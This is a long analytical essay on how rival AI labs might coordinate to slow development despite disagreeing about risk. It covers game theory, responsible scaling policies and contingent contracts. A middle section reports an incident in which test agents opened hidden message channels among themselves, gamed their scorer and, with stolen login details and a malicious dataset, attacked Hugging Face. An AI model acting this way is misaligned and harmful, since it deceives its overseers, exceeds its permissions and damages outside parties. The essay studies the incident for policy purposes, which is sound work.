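For example, suppose that in the two-firm game, private tests have raised each lab's estimate of the risk to 30 per cent. A lab with that estimate should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 26 per cent chance that its rival will too. If each lab puts that chance at only 20 per cent, both keep building, and they would do so at any risk estimate up to 36 per cent. But if both had already stopped, and each could see that the other had, they would stay stopped at any risk estimate above 10 per cent. Two labs that both put the risk at 30 per cent may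 therefore continue a race that they would not have started at that estimate.

According to *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a warning is most credible when the rival receiving it is close to verifying the evidence itself. A lab has little to gain from exaggerating a result that its rival can soon check, and once the rival has run the test, it no longer needs to consider the lab's motives.

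However, some dangers may appear only in the most capable systems. A lab that is a year behind has no such system to test, so when the leader warns of such a danger, it has to take the leader's word. The labs that can check the warning are the leader's closest competitors, which it least wants to help with technical details.

A company that warns about its own powerful model also reveals to rivals how far ahead it is. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can lower the risk of disaster, because firms that learn they are far behind may give up, but can also raise it when firms learn that the race is close.

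The ICML paper also assesses whether current early warning systems are strategy-proof, meaning that no lab could gain by misusing them. It offers a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) about scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers. If labs agreed on the scoring in advance, it would be harder for them to exaggerate or downplay a result afterwards.

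### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for AI developers. The fullest outside account of the attack on it is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs have no usable weakness of the specified kind, so many of the agents had an impossible task.

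OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. But agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages in a shared system for installing software. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They worked out within hours how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. They then put most of their effort into making the cheating look legitimate, because they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to read their records and fail them.

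The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that one agent found login details for the site and later designed a malicious dataset that would make Hugging Face's server hand over unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of agents were using the method, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. About 95 per cent of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test.

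### What OpenAI and the outside investigators reported

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the outsiders' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had already disclosed some embarrassing facts that the outsiders did not examine. At the Black Hat security conference, it described agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and a break-in to its own systems that continued after 13 July.

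In July, OpenAI reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Outside investigators at METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. An attempt to tamper with the scoring is more worrying than ordinary cheating, such as stealing answers, for anyone who hopes that safety tests will settle disagreements about risk.

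A sceptical reader could still find reasons to discount the outside report. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover and could remove any non-public information. OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry and planned repairs were outside their remit. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR states that, apart from the removals it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

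METR acknowledges two further weaknesses. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It says this concern affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The records were also so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

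On the LessWrong forum, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The criticism of the terms is fair, but OpenAI loosened them as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice and gave them a much larger set of records on the last visit.

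eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' records and for $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when the article appeared. The records would make trust less necessary because a rival could check METR's reading for itself, although OpenAI would first have to remove passwords and details of security flaws.

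### Whose reports can a rival discount?

How much weight a report deserves depends on which way its author is likely to slant it. The table uses the same test as before and gives likelihood ratios, in favour of catastrophe for an alarm and in favour of safety for an all-clear.

| What the rival thinks of the tester | Ratio for an alarm | Ratio for an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Completely honest | 5 | 4.2 |
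| One-in-four chance of reporting an alarm whatever the result | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| One-in-four chance of reporting an all-clear whatever the result | 5 | 2.2 |

A company that reports on its own products usually belongs in the bottom row. It has reasons to hide faults, so rivals should take its admissions seriously and be cautious about its reassurances. For example, OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked another company exposed OpenAI to demands for compensation and stricter rules. But a company that says AI in general is too dangerous to develop quickly is also asking its rivals to slow down, so it belongs in the middle row.

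A company that tests a competitor's model also belongs in the middle row. If it looks for faults and finds none, that is strong evidence that the model is safe. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of their own safety tests on the other's models. In September 2026, Musk suggested that leading companies should let competitors test their models before public release, according to Mint, an Indian business newspaper.

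A company can check a competitor's warning about its model by running the same test. Other companies cannot, so they would have to decide which of the two to believe. Two companies that test each other's models might also both test leniently, each hoping for the same treatment in return. Testing before release would have missed the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

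Government institutes have no product to sell and can compare several companies. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, citing an incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute. But governments can have a stake in the AI race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not. A Chinese company could discount a warning from an American institute for the same reason that companies discount warnings from rivals.

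Embedded evaluators are meant to avoid several of these problems. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He says they would be there before anything went wrong and could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an evaluator would also shorten the time a firm can hide its progress from a rival.

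An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may soften its findings, which would put it in the bottom row. If it raised an alarm anyway, that alarm would deserve nearly full weight. But a sceptic might object that people who choose this work tend to be worried about AI already, and so look harder for bad news. Companies could reduce both suspicions by letting a rival choose one of the evaluators, or by using teams with different views of the risk.

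### Who changed position?

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, about two and a half weeks after the reports. He writes that he changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, as it was helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

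He took the name of his plan from *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of frontier companies, and linked to it. A few days before his essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Mint reports that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views. His warning is harder to dismiss as marketing because he had just given up his job and because he accused his own employer as well as its competitor.

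Amodei was careful not to present the attack as a reason to distrust OpenAI. At a conference a few days later, he said it was tempting to attack a competitor after an incident, but more responsible for each company to look at its own record (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). This makes a warning look less like a competitive tactic, because the company giving it accepts some of the blame.

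Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He promised to take in embedded evaluators too. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that Hassabis expressed support as well.

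Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this did not commit him to any policy. The same article wrongly describes the attack as the work of an agent in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", which shows how easily shared evidence can get garbled.

Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not address most of what worried Amodei, because companies use AI to build better AI before they release anything, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI.

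Zuckerberg and Huang rejected an industry-wide slowdown. Zuckerberg argued that people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, so every lab already has a strong incentive to make its models safe. Mint reports that he also said labs risk "significant liability if their models cause harm". Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety and security concerns, and he stressed that it had done so without first asking anyone else to wait. Huang thought companies should "run as fast as they can" but stop if a product turns out to be unsafe, and he saw no need for new laws.

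Zuckerberg's case is different from that of a firm that wants to build because it sees little danger. If safety is profitable for each company separately, there is no dilemma and nothing to negotiate. The delay of Muse fits this view, because users would notice the product's faults. The Hugging Face attack fits less well, because the victim was another company and the model responsible for most of the attack had no customers to lose.

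Liability could fill part of that gap by making a developer pay for harm to outsiders. In a passage from his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, Amodei supports liability but says it is not enough without regulation. The attack caused little economic damage, so a company that expected to pay only for the harm it had done would have had little reason to fear the next one. The larger damage that Amodei predicts might be more than any developer could pay for.

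### Is pacing a "ninja move"?

Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called the pacing campaign "a ninja move". He suggested that it could be both a safety effort and a commercial strategy, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block supported independent evaluations but opposed limits that the leading labs negotiate among themselves, because "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective."

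eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI, had earlier accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that suited it. By September, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto notes that some people read Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy for the sale.

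Critics can point to Amodei's statement in the essay that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company in third place may read this as a proposal to keep everyone in their present positions. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to uphold American "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto.

Actions that disadvantage whoever gives the warning are better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The essay also did not obviously help the company with investors. The analyst Gene Munster said several large AI stocks fell by 4 to 8 per cent after it appeared. But he still thought Anthropic could have a "blockbuster" share sale, and he did not expect any real slowdown, comparing the proposal to driving at 195 miles an hour instead of 200. If investors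 agree with him, talk of pacing does a company very little harm.

Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that other companies will struggle to catch them. If pacing served only those two, Musk and Hassabis would probably have opposed it. Their support is some evidence that it doesn't serve only the leaders, though Musk's version would let him continue the research he needs to catch up.

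Those who dismissed the warning also had commercial interests at stake. Nvidia and Broadcom both make AI chips, and Broadcom's shares fell 4.8 per cent on the Monday after the essay. A limit on the pace of development would make it harder for Meta to catch up. Most people took the side that suited their business, so their positions are weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is.

A self-interested warning can still be true. Dorsey separates a claim that outsiders can check from a remedy that the leading companies would design. A rival can therefore accept evaluators in every lab to learn whether the danger is real without first agreeing to limits that might favour Anthropic.

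OpenAI's critics doubted even its support for outside checks. A few days before Altman's promise, the New York politician Alex Bores complained that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, as Axios reports. A company can more easily dismiss evaluators it invited than evaluators the law requires.

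### Did beliefs move, or only policy?

Altman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis had all warned about AI long before the attack. By June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* was comparing politicians to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. None of the four seems to have published estimates of catastrophic risk both before and after the attack, so it is unclear how much the attack changed their views on the size of the danger.

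Amodei did explain how one of his beliefs had changed. He thought that calls to slow down in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He calls present models an "almost endless gold mine" of such lessons. So his position changed partly because he now thinks a delay would improve safety more. Someone can come to support a slowdown for that reason without thinking AI is more dangerous than they did before.

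The evidence seems to have affected OpenAI more directly. Axios reported that the company paused parts of its frontier development after the attack. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This fits one part of Tan's model, in which a disaster changes a player's behavior only if it lowers that player's confidence in its own system. But OpenAI also faced public criticism, and one of its partners had been damaged, so it might have paused even if its leaders' beliefs had not changed.

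Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that acted on a competitor's incident. It had seen similar but less severe incidents itself, so it did not have to rely on OpenAI's word. Its response is what the ICML model would predict, since Anthropic was close to verifying the evidence for itself. But one case cannot show that Anthropic acted because of its own incidents, since Amodei was already more worried than most.

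Zuckerberg and Huang had access to the same public reports and publicly opposed a slowdown. They may have accepted the facts of the attack but drawn a different lesson from it. Someone who sees the attack as the result of OpenAI's mistake will expect OpenAI to fix it and will not change his view of other companies. Amodei argues that the attack should not be dismissed as one company's failure. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies, which gives his argument some support. A sceptic could reply that the companies had noticed these incidents and that none had led to a catastrophe.

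Even people who knew the subject well could learn from the details. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, listed several things that had surprised her and called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". She had spent days with the raw records, while most company leaders had at best a report that OpenAI had been able to edit.

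The overall pattern gives little reason to hope that a serious incident will persuade sceptics. The leaders who moved towards restraint were already worried, and in the two-firm game their estimates of the risk were never what prevented restraint. The attack may instead have helped by giving them an occasion to say publicly that they would accept limits. Each could then be more confident that some of the others would hold back.

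### What had happened by December?

In the second part of his essay, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November and that the White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. But he no longer relied on other companies to follow Anthropic's example. He asked for a law that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments and audits, and limit how fast companies could let AI improve itself. Such a law would apply to Meta even if Zuckerberg never came to share Amodei's fears.

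Evaluators' access was already a problem by 2 December, when Mowshowitz praised Anthropic and OpenAI for letting them in but wrote that the promise of employee-like access had not "entirely survived contact with reality". Even a company with good intentions has intellectual property to protect, and full access proved expensive and annoying. The same difficulty appears in the ICML model. An evaluator needs to see how a company trains its models to confirm a warning, and those are the details a competitor would most like to have.

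Mowshowitz also doubted that rivals would learn much from written risk reports. He had found the existing ones useful, and often embarrassing for the companies that published them. But he could not see how to specify a report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game if they wanted to. He added that Anthropic itself had shown it would write one document to satisfy a California law and use another for its real decisions.

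He wrote this less than three months after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators access, which was too soon to know whether a sceptical competitor would believe an evaluator's warning more readily than one from Amodei.

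## What can firms agree on while they still disagree?

Two firms that cannot agree on how dangerous AI is may still agree on what each will do if a particular event occurs. Negotiators call such a deal a contingent contract. David Lax and James Sebenius explained in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986) that people with different forecasts can accept the same terms if the terms look good to each of them on their own forecast. For example, a buyer and a seller who disagree about a company's future profits can agree on a low price now and a second payment if profits pass a certain level.

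Max Bazerman and James Gillespie recommended contingent contracts to managers in *Betting on the Future* (1999), because talks often fail when both sides are too sure of their own predictions to compromise. According to *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen*, a guide from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, each side should first describe the future it expects. The two sides then negotiate terms for each future and put both sets in the contract.

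### A bet on a safety test

Suppose two AI firms agree that both will pause if a new model fails a certain safety test. A pause costs each firm 10. One firm is worried and thinks the model has a 60 per cent chance of failing, and that a pause after a failure would save the firm 30 in expected harm. The other is sceptical, puts the chance of failure at 5 per cent, and sees no benefit in pausing even if the model fails.

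| | Worried firm | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model fails | 60% | 5% |
| Expected cost of a pause that depends on the test | 6 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm avoided | 18 | 0 |
| Net value of a pause that depends on the test | 12 | −0.5 |
| Net value of a pause whatever the result | 8 | −10 |

The sceptic would need something worth 10 to accept an unconditional pause, but only a little over 0.5 to accept a conditional one. The worried firm could perhaps offer that much by ending its campaign for a ban. If the test is reliable, the worried firm also prefers the conditional pause, because it does not have to stop work on a model that turns out to be safe.

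An offer like this can reveal what a firm believes. The Program on Negotiation notes that people who have been truthful about their expectations should be happy to take such a bet, perhaps with small changes. *Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* describes a company that offered an artist a royalty on each set of her designs it sold. The company wanted her to spend a lot of time on the work, but its offer suggested that it expected to sell few sets. They settled on a fixed fee, which left the risk with the company, which probably thought the risk was smaller than she did. An AI firm that calls its models safe but refuses to promise a pause after a failed test sends a similarly mixed message, unless it has a good reason to distrust the test.

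Negotiators often overlook these deals. *It's a Bet!*, an article in a psychology journal, argues that they are most likely to find them when they explore thoroughly how to build on their differences, and less likely to when their concern for the relationship is out of balance with their sense of accountability. The head of an AI company answers to shareholders and may care little about getting on with a rival, so if the article is right, there is some reason to expect AI companies to miss such deals.

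### How the bet can fail

The sceptic's promise to pause costs her 0.5 before the test and 10 after a failure. If breaking it would then cost her only 4, she will break it, and a worried firm that foresees this will put little trust in the promise. Each firm could deposit 10 or more and forfeit it if it refuses to pause. But if the sceptic could have earned 5 per cent on that money over a year, a deposit of 10 costs her another 0.5, which doubles her cost of signing.

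A better-chosen test could make the penalty less necessary. Suppose the sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent, and thinks a dangerous model would fail the test 80 per cent of the time and a safe one about 3.5 per cent of the time. She would then expect a failure only about 5 per cent of the time overall, but a failure would raise her estimate of the risk to 32 per cent. That is above the 10 per cent threshold in the two-firm game, so she would now want to pause as long as her rival did too.

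If the skeptical firm's leader thinks safe and dangerous models are equally likely to fail a test, a failure won't change her mind about the danger, and she will look for a way out of the agreement. Before signing, the worried firm should therefore ask her how likely she thinks a failure is and what she would conclude from one.

Vague terms can ruin the deal even if both sides mean to keep it. If the wording lets the sceptic win seven out of ten disputes about whether a model failed, the worried firm's chance of getting a pause falls from 60 to 18 per cent, and the deal's value to it falls from 12 to 3.6. The sceptic's expected loss falls to 0.15, so she has a reason to prefer vague wording. But if she thinks the worried firm could get a pass declared a failure three times in ten, her expected loss rises to 3.35 and she may refuse to sign.

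The contract also gives a firm a motive to help its model pass. The firm could train the model on similar tests, or not look very hard for the dangerous ability. An outside evaluator would make this harder, but may lack sufficient access to the model or independence from the firm.

### The companies' if-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular precaution if specified evidence appears. The best-known examples in AI are responsible scaling policies, which METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop in 2023. Such a policy specifies which AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current safeguards, and when it would have to stop until those safeguards improve.

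METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argues that these policies should appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. If the tests are accurate enough, development will stop where dangerous capabilities appear and continue where the worries were overblown. The forum post *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* adds that even people who think the risk is very small should be able to agree on warning signs.

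Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, made the case at greater length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is an AI model that could guide an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model would have to make sure that determined users could not get this help from it, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer couldn't do both, it should not release or even store the model.

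He calls the commitment "an appealing compromise" between people who expect this ability soon and people who expect it much later or never. The first group expects the commitment to bring important safeguards soon, while the second expects it to require little more than running tests. The worried firm and the sceptic could sign the bet on a safety test for much the same reasons as these two groups.

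Karnofsky also saw that the triggers were vague. His *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) quotes Google's policy, in which the trigger was a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats. The tests companies used were much easier than this task. A model that failed to answer biology questions was clearly far from the danger, but one that answered them well might or might not be close.

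His remedy is a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For instance, a model might have to walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but no practical test could settle the matter further, so the developer should act as if the danger were real. If firms agreed on this in advance, sceptics would lose their best excuse for not acting, though such tests are slow and expensive.

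### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* said that perhaps the policy's most notable aspect was the commitment to pause when the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

In a post on the new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several successes of the old one. The old policy led the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 the company activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. This is Anthropic's own assessment, but outsiders can examine the filters and the other companies' policies.

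The policy did much less to create agreement about the risks. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments. Instead, the evidence fell in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

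Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards anyway, as a precaution. It could do this alone at a reasonable cost. The next levels looked far more expensive. One of them might have required security against the most capable foreign intelligence services, and RAND considers such security "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and had led the work on the new version, describes how this affected the company's judgement in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging, because the policy would then have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he is also married to its president, so readers may want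 a more independent opinion on that point. His description of the pressure is more convincing because it does not flatter the company.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how often the triggers and safeguards changed. In October 2024 the company decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, at the level first considered, no longer required ASL-3 safeguards. In May 2025, the month it activated those safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that disaster was more likely to come from users tricking a model into helping them than from theft of the model. Three of the four revisions between April and July 2026 changed or clarified a threshold, including the threshold for AI that automates AI research, which Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

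Some of these changes may be improvements, since the first version came out when language models were mostly chat programs. But a company that can rewrite the trigger as the evidence arrives has not committed itself to much. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests asking what conditions people would have set in 2020. It argues that AI has already met or nearly met those conditions, such as apparently deceptive behaviour, and that companies should therefore pause.

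In the safety test example, the sceptic was the one likely to back out, but Anthropic backed out even though its leaders are among the most worried in the industry. Its policy was never a contract with a rival, so it would have borne the full burden of a pause without getting any other firm to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This fits the basic two-firm game, in which even a very worried firm builds if its rival builds.

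Karnofsky gives a similar reason. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by a leader as an opportunity. He expects that a company with little interest in safety that made such a promise to look good would abandon it when it started to constrain the company. He preferred to change Anthropic's policy before it reached that point, because a last-minute retreat might have encouraged other companies to weaken theirs.

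### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Companies can try to solve this problem by making their promises depend on what their competitors do. METR suggested a clause of this kind in 2023, and OpenAI included one in the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the clause's conditions, and Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew immediate criticism. The table compares these clauses with three that Anthropic had in force in July 2026.

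| Clause | What has to be true of rivals | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion | Their continued development is unacceptably risky, and the company has tried all other ways to prevent it | It may continue, but must tell its staff, its board and the authorities that this is no longer safe |
| OpenAI | One of them releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may change its requirements, after confirming that the risks have changed and saying so publicly |
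| Anthropic, when clearly ahead | None will soon have a highly capable model | It must delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic, when rivals are careful | All those with such models can argue strongly that the risk is contained | It must match their overall safety, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic, when a rival has a better safeguard | One has a safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | It must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

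METR's and OpenAI's clauses both allow a company to take fewer precautions when a rival is careless. OpenAI also promises that no change will meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it will keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The first condition may be easy to meet, because a second dangerous system may add little risk once a rival has released an equally dangerous one. This is why every firm in Polborn's model ends up as lax as the least cautious. The second condition does more to prevent that outcome, if it means OpenAI must stay more careful than the rival.

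Anthropic's clauses can require it to do more. Under the first, it would act like the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which can slow down until a rival catches up. But the clause applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that nobody else is close, and companies keep their best unreleased models secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the clauses applies.

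The second clause depends on every relevant competitor being careful. If four competitors each independently have an 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all do is only 41 per cent. Two firms could also each promise to match a rival that already has strong safeguards, and both could keep their word without ever having any, because each is waiting for the other to go first. A joint contract avoids this because the same failed test obliges both firms to pause at once.

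Google's first policy left more to the company's discretion. Under it, Google would pause development or release, "or implement additional protocols", if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, according to the Carnegie Endowment article. The policy did not specify which safeguards each threshold required. By 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were suggesting that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

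### Measures worth having on either view

Firms can agree on some precautions because even a leader who doubts the risk of catastrophe has commercial reasons to want them. Suppose better security costs a firm 2 units, and its leader thinks it would prevent a 5 per cent chance of thieves stealing a model worth 60 units to the company. She expects to save 3 units, which is more than the security costs, even if she thinks there is no risk of catastrophe. A rival who worries about catastrophe will welcome the same measure because it keeps a dangerous model away from terrorists.

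Karnofsky (2024) notes in the Carnegie Endowment article that strong security helps against many threats, so firms can agree on it without agreeing on which threat is most likely. He later became less sure about the details, and worries that Anthropic focused so much on preventing model theft that it neglected "unsexy" everyday security.

Firms might also agree to report incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, a sceptic about catastrophic risk could want to know how another company's agents had escaped, simply to prevent an expensive accident at her own. She might still object to publishing details that embarrass her company or help its competitors, so firms would probably agree more easily to report confidentially to a neutral body.

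Even a halt can appeal to people with different fears. Scher and colleagues want one mainly because they expect superintelligence to escape human control, but they argue that it would also help against mass unemployment, misuse and instability between states. Someone who thinks AI will always stay under human control might support a halt for one of those other reasons.

These agreements are easier to reach because they require less of sceptics, and most of the agreements don't slow anyone down. Karnofsky defends this approach. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", and thinks laws can more easily require what companies already do. But in Gan's model, a fivefold rise in safety spending still left the risk above 50 per cent. If the danger comes mostly from speed, the measures that everyone likes will leave much of that danger in place.

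### Paying the sceptic

A worried firm could also compensate the sceptic for slowing down. In the two-firm game, when losing the race did little harm, firm B was in deadlock and expected to gain 0.065 if both firms built. Firm A, which put the risk at 25 per cent, expected to lose about 2.06. A could therefore pay B far more than 0.065 to accept an enforceable pact, and both would expect to be better off.

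The firms can use their disagreement to make the payment cheaper. In the safety test example, suppose the worried firm promises to pay the sceptic 1 if the model passes. The sceptic thinks the model has a 95 per cent chance of passing, so it values the promise at 0.95. The worried firm thinks the chance is only 40 per cent, so it expects to pay 0.4. The sceptic now expects to gain 0.45 from the whole deal, and the worried firm still expects to gain 11.6.

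If firms could earn money by being sceptical, though, worried firms would have a reason to pretend to be sceptical. Paying only after a pass makes this less attractive, since a firm that secretly expects a failure will not expect to be paid very often. Competition law is a more serious obstacle because it generally forbids companies to pay rivals to stay out of a market. The exemption Amodei has asked for would cover discussions about safety, and a payment to hold back a product goes well beyond that.

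Governments have more freedom to make such offers. Scher and colleagues suggest that an alliance led by the United States and China could offer reluctant countries security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could sanction those that still refused. Their proposed halt would also leave today's safe AI applications available, so a country that doubted the danger would give up less.

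### Is it better to sign before the evidence arrives?

Economists who study climate treaties have asked whether countries should negotiate before or after they learn how much a treaty would benefit each of them. In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (1998), Na and Shin found that three countries may cooperate better if they negotiate before, because none of them yet knows whether it will be the one with little to gain.

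The same could be true of three AI firms. Suppose a pact costs each of them 4, and will be worth 9 to one firm, 6 to another and nothing to the third. If no firm knows which of these it will get, each expects a benefit of 5 and signs. Once they know, the third firm refuses. Finus and Pintassilgo (2012) proposed transfers between countries that reduce this harm from learning and can even make learning an advantage. In the example, the firm that gains 9 could give the third firm 4.5 to join and still come out slightly ahead.

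Uncertainty doesn't always help cooperation. In *Systematic Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Kolstad (2007) studied countries that are all unsure about the same thing, such as the overall harm from pollution. He found that this uncertainty made agreements smaller, and that learning could then make them larger or smaller.

The countries in these models share the same probabilities, so applying the results to firms with different priors is an inference. A leader who is sure the pact will be worth nothing to her company behaves like the third firm from the start. Early signing is most useful with leaders who admit they do not know whose systems will prove dangerous.

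Leaders who are sure of themselves may prefer to wait before making a deal. Muhamet Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade* (2004) models negotiators who are each too optimistic about their bargaining power but expect to learn more over time. In this model, optimism delays a deal only when each side expects events to prove it right and the other side to give way.

A simple example shows how this could happen between AI firms. Suppose a pact would create a benefit of 10 for two firms to divide. They can settle now or wait for the safety test, after which whichever firm was right will get 9 and the other 1. The worried firm puts the chance of failure at 60 per cent, so it expects 5.8 from waiting. The sceptic puts it at 5 per cent and expects 8.6. Together they expect 14.4, so no division of the 10 can satisfy both today. They will wait unless the delay would destroy more than about 31 per cent of the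 benefit.

A contingent contract lets the firms sign today and have the test result determine who gets 9 and who gets 1, so each gets the bet it wanted without waiting. This is valuable in AI, where new models may arrive before a study of the old ones is finished. Firms should negotiate before the test result is known, because they can't bet on it afterward.

A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that a long pause would become much more feasible once there was strong evidence of danger. That evidence might persuade a sceptic, but it could also come too late. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* therefore proposes that states write the rules in advance and activate them if AI reaches agreed red lines. The proposal is partly an answer to LeCun, who has compared worrying about extinction now to worrying about jet engine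 safety in 1920. Someone who shares his view should expect such a treaty to impose little burden for a long time.

### Duties that bind whatever a firm believes

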